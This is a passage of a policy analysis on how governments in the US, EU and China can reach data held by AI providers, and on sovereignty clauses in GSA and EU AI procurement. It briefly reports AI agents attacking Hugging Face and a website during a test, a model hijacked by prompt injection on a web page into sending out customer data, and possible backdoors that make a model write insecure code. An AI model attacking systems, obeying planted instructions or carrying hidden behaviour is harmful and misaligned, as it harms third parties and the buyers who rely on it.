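In 2022 the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre on this point. Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen (2022), in *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities*, concluded that American courts can have jurisdiction over a European company with an American office, and even over one that only sells to Americans. They sort companies without an office roughly by how hard they try to win American customers:

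- A company that runs a separate American website or advertises there is likely to be covered.
- A company whose ordinary website happens to attract Americans may be covered, depending on its revenue from them and how much it knows about them.
- A company that blocks American visitors, but ends up with a few American users anyway, is probably not covered.

A 2018 appeals ruling about a German software company shows how little American business can be enough to give American courts jurisdiction over a foreign company. The company had no American office, phone number or advertising. It took payment only in euros, and its contracts specified German law and German courts. But its website was in English and did not block Americans, and over about three years it had 156 American customers, who brought in just under $200,000. The judges called it a close case but held that there was jurisdiction.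 The ruling is only a rough guide to demands for customer data, because it came from an ordinary civil dispute in which nobody was asking for customers' emails.

Legal scholars at the University of Cologne also concluded, in an opinion for Germany's interior ministry, that US authorities' access depends on who controls the data, not where the data are stored. heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* summarises the opinion, which became public through a freedom of information request. US authorities can therefore demand data from a German subsidiary's data centre if the American parent has the final say. They can also demand data from purely European companies that have relevant business in the United States.

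Swire and Daskal describe narrower limits. They write that the Act doesn't apply to a European company that operates only outside the United States, and that the crime under investigation must be one that American law covers. They also write that American courts can't currently issue a warrant to a company outside American territory. If so, the websites with a few American customers have much less to fear than Ramos and colleagues suggest, because a court might have jurisdiction over them but couldn't issue them a warrant.

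For companies with no American presence, Swire and Daskal's view seems closer to what would happen in practice. Ramos and colleagues mention a foreign company that American courts fined $50,000 for each day it ignored a grand jury subpoena, but even they doubt that anyone could collect such a fine from a company with nothing in the United States.

Mistral is in a different position because it has American customers and a California office, where the government could serve a warrant. Ramos and colleagues explain that the case has to relate to a company's activities in the United States unless the company is practically at home there, so American prosecutors couldn't get every file in Paris. Still, a French customer who chose Mistral only to escape the CLOUD Act would have reduced the risk without eliminating it.

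The nationality of a provider's employees does matter. American courts can order American citizens and residents to produce evidence even when they live abroad, and fine them up to $100,000 if they refuse. Officials can also simply ask for the data, and Ramos and colleagues cite research suggesting that more than nine in ten people agree to intrusive electronic searches when pressed. They therefore advise European companies that want to avoid the Act not to give American staff access to the relevant data. By that standard, an American engineer in Berlin with access to the data creates more legal risk than a data centre in Virginia that holds nothing sensitive.

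### How narrow is the power in practice?

The law firm CMS thinks fears about the CLOUD Act are exaggerated. Its *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty* reports that Microsoft received 173 law enforcement requests worldwide for business customers' cloud data in the second half of 2024. Microsoft gave American authorities content from only five non-American business customers whose data were outside the United States, and none of those customers were in the EU, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Switzerland. Amazon says its cloud division has not handed over any such content from business or government customers since it began counting in 2020.

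CMS also points out that an American prosecutor who wants data held abroad must first get approval from the Justice Department's international affairs office. The Justice Department lists more than a dozen other countries that claim the right to demand data stored abroad, including Britain, France, Ireland and Spain.

These figures are reassuring for most companies. An American prosecutor who wants a German manufacturer's files can usually ask German authorities, and has little reason to risk a diplomatic dispute. But the figures come from the providers, leave out requests from intelligence agencies, and concern business customers, who aren't the people police usually investigate. The low numbers also reflect restraint by the American government, and that restraint could end. In June 2026, the government used export controls to cut off a model for every foreigner, which it had never done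 before.

In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened. Critics of American cloud providers have quoted his admission ever since. Any lawyer for a company under American law would have had to admit the same, and Microsoft's figures fit his statement that it had never happened.

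A provider can challenge an order for conflicting with foreign law, but the CLOUD Act's own procedure for this is narrow. The provider must reasonably believe that the customer isn't American and doesn't live in the United States, and that disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Britain has such an agreement but Germany doesn't, so for a German customer the provider has to rely on comity, an older principle under which judges weigh the interests of both countries. CMS knows of no cloud provider that has tested this in court.

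The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, so a company that obeys an American warrant could face a European fine. Judges may take this conflict more seriously than they have taken the French blocking statute, because European privacy regulators do impose large fines.

Encryption is the usual technical protection against these demands. The CLOUD Act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt data, so a provider that stores encrypted files without the key has no readable data to hand over. The Cologne scholars are less confident, arguing that American procedural rules oblige companies to preserve evidence and that a provider which regularly receives requests could face fines or criminal consequences if it gives up its own access to the data. CMS's reading seems better supported, because the Justice Department describes the Act as neutral on encryption.

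But encryption helps less with AI than with storage, because a model normally needs the readable text of a prompt to answer it. Whoever runs the model could usually read that text too, at least while the model is working. Customers who want protection therefore need to ask how long the provider keeps prompts as well as who holds the keys, since authorities can't use a later warrant to obtain prompts that nobody has kept.

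### Foreign intelligence

Intelligence agencies have a separate power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to order American communications companies to hand over the messages of non-Americans believed to be abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that a special court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, but no judge approves the individual targets. The official estimate for 2025 was 349,823 targets.

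FISA's definition of a communications company includes the services that the CLOUD Act covers, and Congress widened it in 2024 to include other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. AI providers probably qualify. Anthropic's transparency report lists FISA among the ways the government can request users' content.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it, but surveillance under it has continued. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), existing orders remain valid until they expire, and companies that disobey them can still face contempt proceedings. The Brennan Center, an American legal advocacy group, says the FISA court last gave its approval on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. Yahoo challenged an earlier version of this rule in 2008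 by refusing an order after the underlying law had expired, and lost.

Officials have asked Congress to restore Section 702 of FISA, and members of both parties want to do so before the new Congress takes office in January. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports on privacy advocates who oppose this and want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that a warrant requirement would cover only searches for Americans, so it would not help anyone else. Congress had not settled the matter when that article was written in early December.

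If Section 702 lapses in March, agencies will generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would protect a Spanish architect's chats quite well, but a Spanish ministry's much less. The law counts a foreign government as a foreign power, so the public bodies that worry most about American surveillance would remain legitimate targets.

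The customer's nationality matters most here. An American who uses ChatGPT in Ohio can't be a target under Section 702, but a Dutch person who uses it in the Netherlands can. Customers can switch to a European provider with no American presence, which Section 702 orders can't reach, but American agencies can still collect communications abroad without any company's help under a 1981 presidential order.

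### Lawsuits between private parties

A court can also order a provider to keep customers' data for a lawsuit that doesn't involve those customers. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting logs of ChatGPT's output, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. According to Willison, in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the order covered supposedly temporary private chats and output sold to business customers through OpenAI's API. OpenAI's policy had been to delete the API output after 30 days.

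The judge wanted to stop OpenAI from destroying possible evidence that its model repeats newspaper articles. Her order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it, which was a difficulty for OpenAI because it has European customers. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. The court later ordered it to give the newspapers' lawyers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

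OpenAI had to keep the logs because it was the defendant and the logs were evidence about its own product. It is harder for a litigant to get a stranger's chats from an AI company. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, argues that the Stored Communications Act probably stops AI companies from giving chat content to private litigants who subpoena it, so litigants would have to demand the chats from the user instead.

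Providers that Americans can easily sue, including some European companies, carry more of this risk because American litigants can demand so many documents. If an American publisher sued Mistral in California, the court could order Mistral to preserve its logs too. A French court could order Mistral or OpenAI to preserve evidence, but probably not on this scale.

### Demands from Europe, Canada and China

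The EU's e-Evidence rules began to apply on 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. A prosecutor in Munich, for example, can now send an order directly to a provider's representative in another EU country, without asking that country's authorities to collect the data. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2% of its worldwide turnover if it doesn't. An order for content generally requires a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

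The rules apply to any covered provider that offers services in the EU, wherever its data and headquarters are. Daskal noted this similarity to the CLOUD Act when the Commission first proposed them. It isn't settled whether the rules cover chatbots. Apart from communications services, they cover services that store or process data for users only if storage is a defining part of the service. A chatbot that keeps years of conversations might meet that test, while a model that a business calls through an API might not.

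Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), the Irish company that serves European users asks authorities for an order under Irish law. In most cases, it expects authorities from other countries to go through the Irish government. If the EU's e-Evidence rules cover ChatGPT, a German prosecutor no longer has to go through the Irish government.

The American ban on giving content to foreign authorities could still hinder a European demand for chats. The e-Evidence rules let a provider object that obeying would break another country's law, and a court in the prosecutor's own country then decides. OpenAI could try this argument if its American company controls the European chats, but it would have to admit that control, and an American prosecutor could use the admission to support a demand for the same chats. The American and Irish companies use the same portal for government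 requests, which doesn't settle who controls the chats but doesn't suggest complete separation either.

A Canadian case shows that European providers can also face demands for data from foreign authorities. In April 2024 an Ontario court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVH, a French cloud company, to give the police account data linked to four IP addresses. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. OVH replied that its Canadian subsidiary had no access to the data and that handing it over would break French law. In September 2025 a judge ordered it to comply anyway, and OVH applied for a review of the decision.

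OVH markets itself as a European alternative to American clouds, so the case embarrassed it. The intrusion was smaller because the police wanted subscriber and account details, not the contents of anyone's files. But the reasoning is much like that of the CLOUD Act. A court used its authority over a subsidiary to demand data that other companies in the group held abroad. A European provider that opens offices around the world to win customers also exposes itself to such demands from more governments.

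China's rules are the broadest and the least transparent. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work and keep that work secret. The Data Security Law also requires companies to cooperate when police or state security bodies collect data for an investigation. Neither law requires an independent judge to approve the demand, and a company that objected to a demand would have no realistic way to fight it in public. The Chinese government says it doesn't ask companies to break other countries' laws, and that the intelligence law also protects people's lawful rights.

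The reach of China's intelligence law depends more on nationality than that of the CLOUD Act, because it covers Chinese organisations and citizens in general. DeepSeek stores its chatbot users' data in China, so the authorities there can reach it whatever the company's nationality. In June 2025 a senior American official said that DeepSeek was passing user information to China's surveillance apparatus, but offered no public evidence, and outsiders have no good way to check the claim.

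For a foreigner abroad, American and Chinese intelligence rules differ less than their reputations suggest, since neither requires a judge to approve the individual target. In the United States, however, a court reviews the rules every year, companies have fought orders there, and statistics are published. These safeguards help more by making abuse easier to discover than by making collection rare.

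### What a sovereign cloud changes

American cloud companies have responded to these worries with "sovereign" clouds, which come in two main forms. In one, the American company sets up a separate European business, as Amazon did with its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, which has its own German companies and staff in the EU. In the other, a European company runs the American company's software as its own business. Bleu, owned by the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's services this way, and Thales, a French defence company, has a similar arrangement with Google called S3NS.

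An Amazon-style cloud makes it harder in practice for American authorities to get customers' data. An order to Amazon in Seattle would have to pass through German managers and technicians, who have their own legal duties and might refuse. But Ramos and colleagues say that a company that wants to avoid the CLOUD Act can't have an American parent, because courts would treat the parent as controlling its subsidiary's data. CMS agrees that an American-owned European company remains subject to the Act. Customers are therefore relying on internal separation that an American judge may not respect.

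Bleu's structure protects data better because Microsoft supplies the software but shouldn't hold the data. However, Bleu's co-owner Capgemini has a large business in the United States, and a prosecutor could argue that an owner under American jurisdiction controls data in its joint venture. The strength of that argument depends on the contracts and voting rights between the owners, but it seems much weaker than the argument against a wholly owned subsidiary.

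The American government can still cut off supply to a separately run cloud. If an export order stopped Microsoft from sending updates, Bleu would keep its customers' data but slowly lose the ability to run the service safely. Governments have started to write these distinctions into purchasing rules that grade suppliers by their exposure to foreign law.

Running a closed AI model in a separately owned cloud is harder than running ordinary software there, because the developer has to put the model's weights on machines that another company controls. Developers guard their weights closely, so the strongest models may reach such clouds late or not at all. Google offers a partial solution, a version of its Gemini models that customers can run on their own hardware without a connection to Google. Google then never holds the prompts, so it has none to hand over under a warrant.

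### The same prompt in three places

Suppose an employee of a Munich insurance company asks a model to summarise a customer's medical claim. The insurer could send the prompt to an American provider's model in a Frankfurt data centre, use a Mistral model on Microsoft's cloud, or download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own servers.

| Set-up | United States | Germany and other EU countries | China |
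|---|---|---|---|
| American model, hosted by its provider in Frankfurt | Warrant to the provider; intelligence order if an agency targets the user | Order to the provider's European company, or a search in Frankfurt | No legal route to the provider's data |
| French model on an American cloud in Europe | The same routes, through the cloud company | Order to the cloud company's European business; order to Mistral for anything it holds | No legal route to the cloud company's data |
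| Chinese open-weight model on the insurer's own servers | Only through the insurer, if it has American operations | Search of the insurer or order to it | No Chinese company has the data |

German authorities can always demand the prompt from the insurer. They need the provider's cooperation only if the insurer has deleted its copy or they don't want the insurer to know about the investigation.

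In this example, replacing the American model with Mistral's barely changes American access, because Microsoft still holds the data. Depending on the contract, Mistral may never see the prompt, in which case French investigators would have to go to Microsoft as well. To benefit from a French provider, the insurer would have to buy the service from Mistral on computers that Mistral or another European company runs. The main remaining route for an American warrant would then be Mistral's Californian office, and it would be a narrow one, because an insurance claim in Munich seldom has much to do with Mistral's business in California.

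Of the three models, the Chinese one is the safest for the data, as long as the insurer runs it without outside help. China's intelligence law can compel DeepSeek, but DeepSeek doesn't hold the data. The insurer probably doesn't count as a provider under the Stored Communications Act, since it isn't selling storage or processing to the public. If the insurer has an American branch, prosecutors could subpoena its own records, as they could before anyone used AI.

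The weights can't send anything to Hangzhou by themselves, so the danger comes from the software around them. If the insurer lets the model browse the web or use other tools, a malicious instruction on a web page could trick it into sending customers' data to whoever planted the instruction, who would not need a warrant. CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to mislead in this way than American ones.

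## What do nationality clauses in government AI contracts achieve?

Unlike a regulator, a government buying AI can make access to logs or tests a condition of the sale and stop paying if the provider refuses. It can also use the contract to exclude foreign providers. Officials call contract terms that limit a supplier's exposure to foreign ownership, law or control "sovereignty requirements".

The most detailed recent examples are a contract clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can order from, and the Cloud and AI Development Act, a bill the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. Neither is in force. The GSA clause is mainly about who made the model, while the European bill is mainly about who runs the computers.

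### The American clause

GSA published its first draft of clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026. The draft allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", meaning those "developed and produced in the United States", and prohibited any AI component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled.

The definition came from M-25-22, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum to agencies on buying AI. The memorandum told agencies to maximise their use of American AI, but GSA turned this preference into a ban.

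The ban was probably impossible to obey, because AI developers everywhere build on open-source software and published research from other countries. The definition was also hard to apply. Google is an American company, but its AI division is headquartered in London and does some of its work on the Gemini models there, so it isn't obvious that Gemini was "developed and produced in the United States".

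After strong criticism from industry, GSA published a second draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two versions. Contractors would now have to "maximize the use of" language models that meet tests of US jurisdiction and control. They could use incidental foreign parts, such as open-source components or published research, if these created no risk of foreign control.

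The new test is closer to what the government should worry about, because a company's home government can give it orders wherever its engineers work. But the word "maximize" is vague. A contractor that wanted to use Mistral would presumably have to explain why no American model would do, and approval would depend largely on the official who reviewed the explanation.

The June draft covers only contracts in which a language model processes government data, and it exempts models inside common products such as word processors. However, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, point out that its requirements pass down the whole supply chain to developers and operators who may have no contract with the government. Pullin and colleagues add that some of these companies may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

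GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), describes the June text as a draft for comment. GSA accepted comments until 3 August and said it might then go through formal rulemaking or adopt the clause as a "deviation", an exception to the normal purchasing rules. It doesn't appear to have done either by early December. Pullin and colleagues expected GSA to add the clause to existing contracts in bulk, through the next update of its largest contracting programme.

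### Which terms give real oversight?

Most of the clause has nothing to do with nationality. These terms would give an agency some oversight of any vendor:

- The contractor must report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours to the contracting officer and to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It must then send daily updates until it has resolved the problem.
- After an incident that involves government data, it must keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days.
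- The government can run automated tests on the system at any time, without warning and with its own benchmarks.
- The system must be able to summarise the steps between a question and its answer, including any sources it retrieved, in a record that officials can audit.
- Within 30 days of winning the contract, the contractor must say whether anyone has modified or configured the model to comply with foreign law.
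- It must give 30 days' notice before it adds or replaces a model or service provider. It must also report changes that could increase bias or weaken safety within seven days of identifying them.
- On request, it must hand over existing documentation, such as reports on the model's limitations and the methods used to test it.

All of these requirements appear in the March text, and Pullin and colleagues list most of them among those GSA kept in June. If GSA deleted the paragraph on American AI, they would all work just as well for a French model.

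The most unusual term is the duty to disclose changes made to comply with foreign law. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so a vendor of a Chinese model would have to disclose any changes made for that purpose. But the term would also cover an American company that had adjusted its model to satisfy the EU's AI Act, because GSA's wording doesn't distinguish between censorship and safety rules.

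The testing right covers the system only "as deployed and configured for government users", so officials would learn how the product behaves but not what it could do without its safeguards. AISI and CAISI can sometimes get versions without safeguards.

The documentation right is also limited. The contractor only has to supply documents it already has, and the June draft adds an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A vendor could probably use this exception to withhold most details of its training data, which the European Commission can demand under the AI Act.

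The incident term is written for ordinary security breaches, such as a leak of an agency's files. It borrows a statutory definition that covers threats to information or information systems in general. The literal wording might include last summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But GSA probably meant incidents that affect the government's own data, and a contractor's lawyers would certainly argue this.

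These terms are fairly easy to enforce because the government controls the payments. It can suspend use of the system or end the contract. It can claim the cost of removing the system only if it ends the contract because the system broke the clause's separate rules on truthfulness and political neutrality. The main contractor is usually an American company, so GSA doesn't need to recover money from a foreign developer. But the contractor has to get the developer to cooperate, which may be hard if the developer is much larger.

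An American vendor may still reject the government's terms. The March draft gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and prohibited systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. Anthropic had rejected much the same demand from the Pentagon a week earlier. GSA dropped both terms in June.

### The European levels

The European Commission's case for its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) starts with the cloud market. The Commission reports that EU companies' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, and that three non-EU companies hold more than 70%. These figures cover cloud computing in general, so they provide little evidence about AI models, and the main comparison ends before ChatGPT became popular.

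The bill would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels". The criteria below come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Criterion | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor, with a yearly review | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Location | Provider established in the EU, with its infrastructure and assets there | Also staff; subcontractors established in the EU too | As level 2 | As level 2 |
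| Customer data | Stay in the EU unless the customer requires otherwise | Also never used to train a foreign-operated AI system | As level 2 | As level 2, but no exceptions for sensitive data |
| Staff | No citizenship rule | EU citizens available if the customer needs them | EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
| Technical support | Can come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Only from within the EU | Only by EU residents and companies free of foreign control | As level 3 |
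| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed, unless the home country requires early reports of software flaws | Allowed, if the provider proves the controller can't read data, disrupt the service or impose foreign sanctions | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the country | Not allowed |
| Software | No specific rule for European-controlled providers | Full list of components; remote controls blocked; plan for replacing foreign suppliers | As level 2 | No foreign control over the design or maintenance of components |
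| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | EU certificate, "substantial" or higher | As level 2 | EU certificate, "high" |

Although the bill never mentions China, its level 1 rule on software flaws probably excludes every Chinese-controlled cloud company. China's 2021 rules require makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days. Alibaba therefore couldn't truthfully give the guarantee the bill requires, even if it put its servers in Frankfurt and hired only Germans.

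American companies could meet level 1 by keeping their infrastructure and data in Europe and operating through a European company. Level 2 would be much harder because the provider would have to show that its home government couldn't disrupt the service. An American provider that controlled its European service from the United States would struggle to convince an auditor of that after the order that took Anthropic's Fable offline in June. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* says an American provider may have to separate its European operations to a significant degree.

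The rules on control are at least precise. Auditors would trace all shareholders up to the ultimate owners and examine who appoints the board, who can veto strategic decisions and whether anyone has influence through loans or commercial ties. This is a more thorough version of the control test that courts have used to decide a company's nationality. But the criteria don't cover hardware, so a level 4 service could run entirely on American-designed chips. An American ban on chip exports would not stop the service immediately, but would make it hard to expand or repair.

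### Who would have to buy what?

Article 29 would require each member state to carry out a risk assessment within a year of the law taking effect, and at least every two years afterwards. The state would first identify the public services that use cloud computing and matter for public order, in sectors such as energy, health, policing and defence. It would then choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each, considering how sensitive the data are and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do.

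The Commission could overrule a member state that chose the wrong level. A public body that had to change its provider would get up to 12 months to move. All other public bodies would need at least level 1.

Few services would need the strictest levels. In *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, reproduced on Mondaq, William Fry says that around a fifth of public-sector workloads would fall under level 2 and gives the Commission's working assumption for level 4 as about 1%. Public bodies could also buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one was adequate, if a recent tender had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much. The first exception could matter a lot for AI, because a ministry that needs the strongest available model could argue that no European service is adequate.

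### Does the bill cover AI?

Despite its name, the bill applies the four levels only to cloud services. A model that a company hosts and sells over the internet probably counts as a cloud service, because EU cybersecurity law defines cloud computing broadly, but a model that a ministry downloads and runs on its own machines doesn't.

Even for hosted models, the criteria mostly concern the host. A French cloud company could offer a DeepSeek model at level 2 or 3 if it listed the components and blocked any feature that would let outsiders interfere. Level 4 is less clear, because it forbids foreign control over the development of software components, and DeepSeek developed the model. But a cloud company could argue that the rule doesn't cover a model's weights, because the bill defines software as computer code and weights are numbers.

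The bill's measure for AI systems themselves is milder. Public bodies buying innovative AI or cloud services would have to give some credit for contributions to European industry, such as using European technology or hardware. These criteria can't decide a contract, and the bill's recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, would both have to approve the bill, and neither appears to have settled its position yet. The law firm Covington expects the levels to be one of the main points of dispute, according to its blog, Inside Global Tech. The law would apply a year after it enters into force, so few ministries would have to change providers before 2028.

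The Commission has already tried the approach on its own purchases. The Brussels Times' *EU's €180m cloud contract sparks scrutiny over sovereignty scoring system* reports that in April 2026 the Commission awarded four providers a €180 million contract for "sovereign cloud" services. The Commission used an earlier framework with two sovereignty scores, and later had to publish a clarification after questions about how it had applied them.

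### Is it protectionism?

Industry critics see the bill as a way to protect European companies from American competition. CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* makes a milder argument, that regulation should improve security without weakening competition or global integration. Inside Global Tech writes that the industry criteria would favor companies that do their research and manufacturing in the EU. It also warns that public bodies might delay using the cloud while they wait for the risk assessments.

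The Commission answers that it is protecting public order. It lists risks such as espionage, sabotage, sudden sanctions and monopoly pricing, and argues that the "sovereign" services of the American cloud companies don't solve the main problem, because foreign law still applies to them. Virkkunen said she wanted to make sure nobody could activate a "kill switch", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. She added that the CLOUD Act makes level 3 difficult for American companies.

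The security argument for levels 2 to 4 is good. The risks are real, the strictest rules would apply to few services, and level 2 would stay open to foreign companies that can separate their operations. Other parts of the bill are harder to defend on security grounds. To approve a country for level 3, the Commission would have to check that the country keeps its market open to European cloud companies and gives them equal access to public contracts. Neither condition affects whether the country could shut a service down. Using servers made in Europe also doesn't make a ministry's data safer from an American warrant.

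The Commission also says it wants European providers to have a larger market share by 2035, so the bill looks like a security measure that also serves industrial policy. Some European companies want it to go further on both. Eurosmart, a European industry association, calls in its *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) for compulsory sovereignty assessments in highly critical sectors and for the use of level 3 or 4 services there. The American government has little ground to object, since its own policy is to maximise purchases of American AI.

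Level 3 also requires that a country have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions that European law doesn't accept. Read strictly, this could rule out Britain and Japan as well as the United States, because most developed countries have export control and sanctions laws. The Commission would probably read it more loosely for countries it trusts, which would make approval a political decision.

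### Bans on Chinese models

Governments have also excluded Chinese AI by name. In early 2025 Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems, and Texas and New York barred it from state devices. The Czech government followed that July. The defence policy law that Congress passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and bars contractors from using that AI on Pentagon work.

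A ban on DeepSeek's app has a clear purpose, because the app sends users' prompts to China. It is also easy to apply, since officials only need to block one product. But a ban on one company does not cover competitors such as Alibaba and Moonshot, and it may not cover products other companies have built on Chinese model weights.

American companies, including Airbnb and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, have built on Chinese models. A clause that restricts only the provider's nationality would not cover this, but a government could bar every Chinese model from its contracts, whoever runs it.

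The usual reasons to avoid a foreign provider are weak for open-weight models, because the developer doesn't receive the data and can't switch the model off.

The better argument for a ban is that a developer could train a model to write insecure code in rare circumstances, and testers have no reliable way to rule this out. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than American ones, but that finding supports a minimum security standard more than a ban, since an American or French model could fail the same test. A ban on open weights makes sense for a weapons system, where one hidden fault could be disastrous, but much less sense for a tool that summarises public comments on a planning application.

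If the government wants a ban, it has to know which models its contractors use. GSA's March draft required contractors to disclose every AI system they used in performing a contract. If a contractor's coding tool runs on a Chinese model, that requirement would probably achieve more than a list of banned names.

### Three providers under both schemes

The table applies the American drafts and the European bill to OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. DeepSeek appears twice because the result depends on who runs the model.

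| Model and host | GSA, March draft | GSA, June draft | EU bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, hosted by OpenAI | Allowed only if it has no foreign components | Preferred | Level 1 with European infrastructure; level 2 with a largely separate European operation; not level 3 or 4 |
| Mistral model, hosted by Mistral in France | Banned | Possible if the contractor can justify it | Probably up to level 3; level 4 depends on its software |
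| DeepSeek model, hosted by DeepSeek | Banned | Very unlikely | Not even level 1 |
| DeepSeek weights, hosted by a local company | Banned | Unlikely, since the model is more than an incidental part | Up to level 3, if the host qualifies |

Mistral might not reach level 3. Auditors would have to check whether its American investors or the Dutch company ASML can block strategic decisions, though Dutch control wouldn't count as foreign. Mistral would also have to separate its Californian business from the French parent. That requirement is one of the more useful parts of the bill, because an American warrant could otherwise reach the company through its Californian office.

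The two schemes disagree most about DeepSeek's weights running on a local company's servers. GSA's drafts would exclude the weights because DeepSeek made them, while the European levels would mostly accept them because a local company runs them. The European approach is more accurate for a buyer worried about data access or a sudden shutdown, but the American approach is better for one worried about hidden behaviour in the model, which the European criteria hardly examine.

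OpenAI's model could also do better under the bill if a European-owned company hosted it. That company could qualify for level 3 while using American software, provided it had a plan to replace that software. But OpenAI would have to let the company hold the model's weights, which developers of the strongest models rarely allow.

### What a nationality clause can't secure

The European levels would reduce a ministry's exposure to foreign orders. A level 3 host would have no foreign parent company that could receive a warrant or shutdown order for the ministry's service, and would need a plan for losing a foreign software supplier. GSA's preference for American models would also reduce American agencies' exposure to foreign orders, though that risk was already small. The orders that have disrupted their AI supply came from the US government, as when President Trump told agencies to stop using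 Claude.

Neither scheme's nationality rules would give the buyer documents about how the developer trained the model, permission to test it, or notice of incidents. A level 4 provider could meet all the criteria and still refuse to let a ministry run its own tests. Its auditor would see a list of software components, but the audit covers foreign control, not whether the model gives dangerous advice. Other European laws require some incident reports, including from foreign-owned providers.

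Ordinary contract terms can fill much of this gap with vendors from any country. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required European banks' contracts with technology suppliers to include help during incidents and, for critical functions, rights of access, inspection and audit. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell to European banks under this law, so American companies will accept such terms when a large group of customers must insist on them.

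A ministry could start with GSA's list and add terms for the risks that nationality clauses are supposed to cover. The vendor could promise to report any order from its home government that limits the service, unless the law forbids disclosure, and to keep the old model available while the ministry tests a replacement. GSA's drafts include a similar term, under which the government would get access to a new version for 30 days before the vendor withdraws the old one. In June 2026 such promises would not have kept Fable running, because Anthropic couldn't lawfully refuse the order, but a customer with a tested substitute would have lost much less.

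Contract terms depend on bargaining power. GSA has a lot of it because it buys for the whole federal government, but a town council that wants unannounced tests of a frontier model will probably have to accept the standard terms or go without the model. Small buyers can get better terms by purchasing together, and the Commission's bill would let it buy AI systems on behalf of public bodies across the EU. Joint purchasing may help oversight more than the assurance levels if the Commission writes testing and reporting rights into the shared contracts.

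A contract can't override the vendor's home law. An American company may receive an order that it can't disclose to its customer, and Chinese law may stop a Chinese company from sharing data or details of a software flaw. A nationality clause helps here by excluding vendors whose governments could stop them from keeping their promises.

With open weights, the buyer often has no contract with the developer. A ministry that pays a German company to run a DeepSeek model can require that company to keep logs, report incidents and allow tests. But it can't require anything of DeepSeek, and the German company doesn't have the training records. The ministry also can't require anything of Mistral if it downloads a Mistral model under a free licence. To get Mistral's training records, it has to pay Mistral for the model and make the records a condition of the purchase.

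## Can someone harmed by a foreign provider sue and collect?

Many of the people an AI provider harms never had a contract with it, so they can only go to court. Courts abroad are more willing to enforce damages than fines, which gives these people one advantage over a regulator.

People harmed by a foreign AI provider can often sue in their own country. European courts, for example, have already ruled against two American AI companies, OpenAI and Suno. Collecting is harder and depends mostly on whether the defendant has assets in a country that will enforce the judgment.

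### Whom to sue, and where

The claimant first has to work out which company to sue, because the law treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate and each is normally liable only for what it did. A Spanish ChatGPT subscriber has a contract with OpenAI's Dublin company and can sue it like any other EU company. The owner of a German website that OpenAI's agents attacked during a test is in a worse position, because the American company presumably ran the test and the Dublin company could say it wasn't involved.

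EU privacy law requires foreign companies to appoint representatives, but these are not much help either. In 2021 the High Court in London threw out a claim against the British representative of an American database company, holding that a GDPR representative is a point of contact and isn't liable for the company's breaches. EU data protection authorities take a similar view. An Austrian user can contact DeepSeek's representative in Vienna but probably can't collect damages from it.

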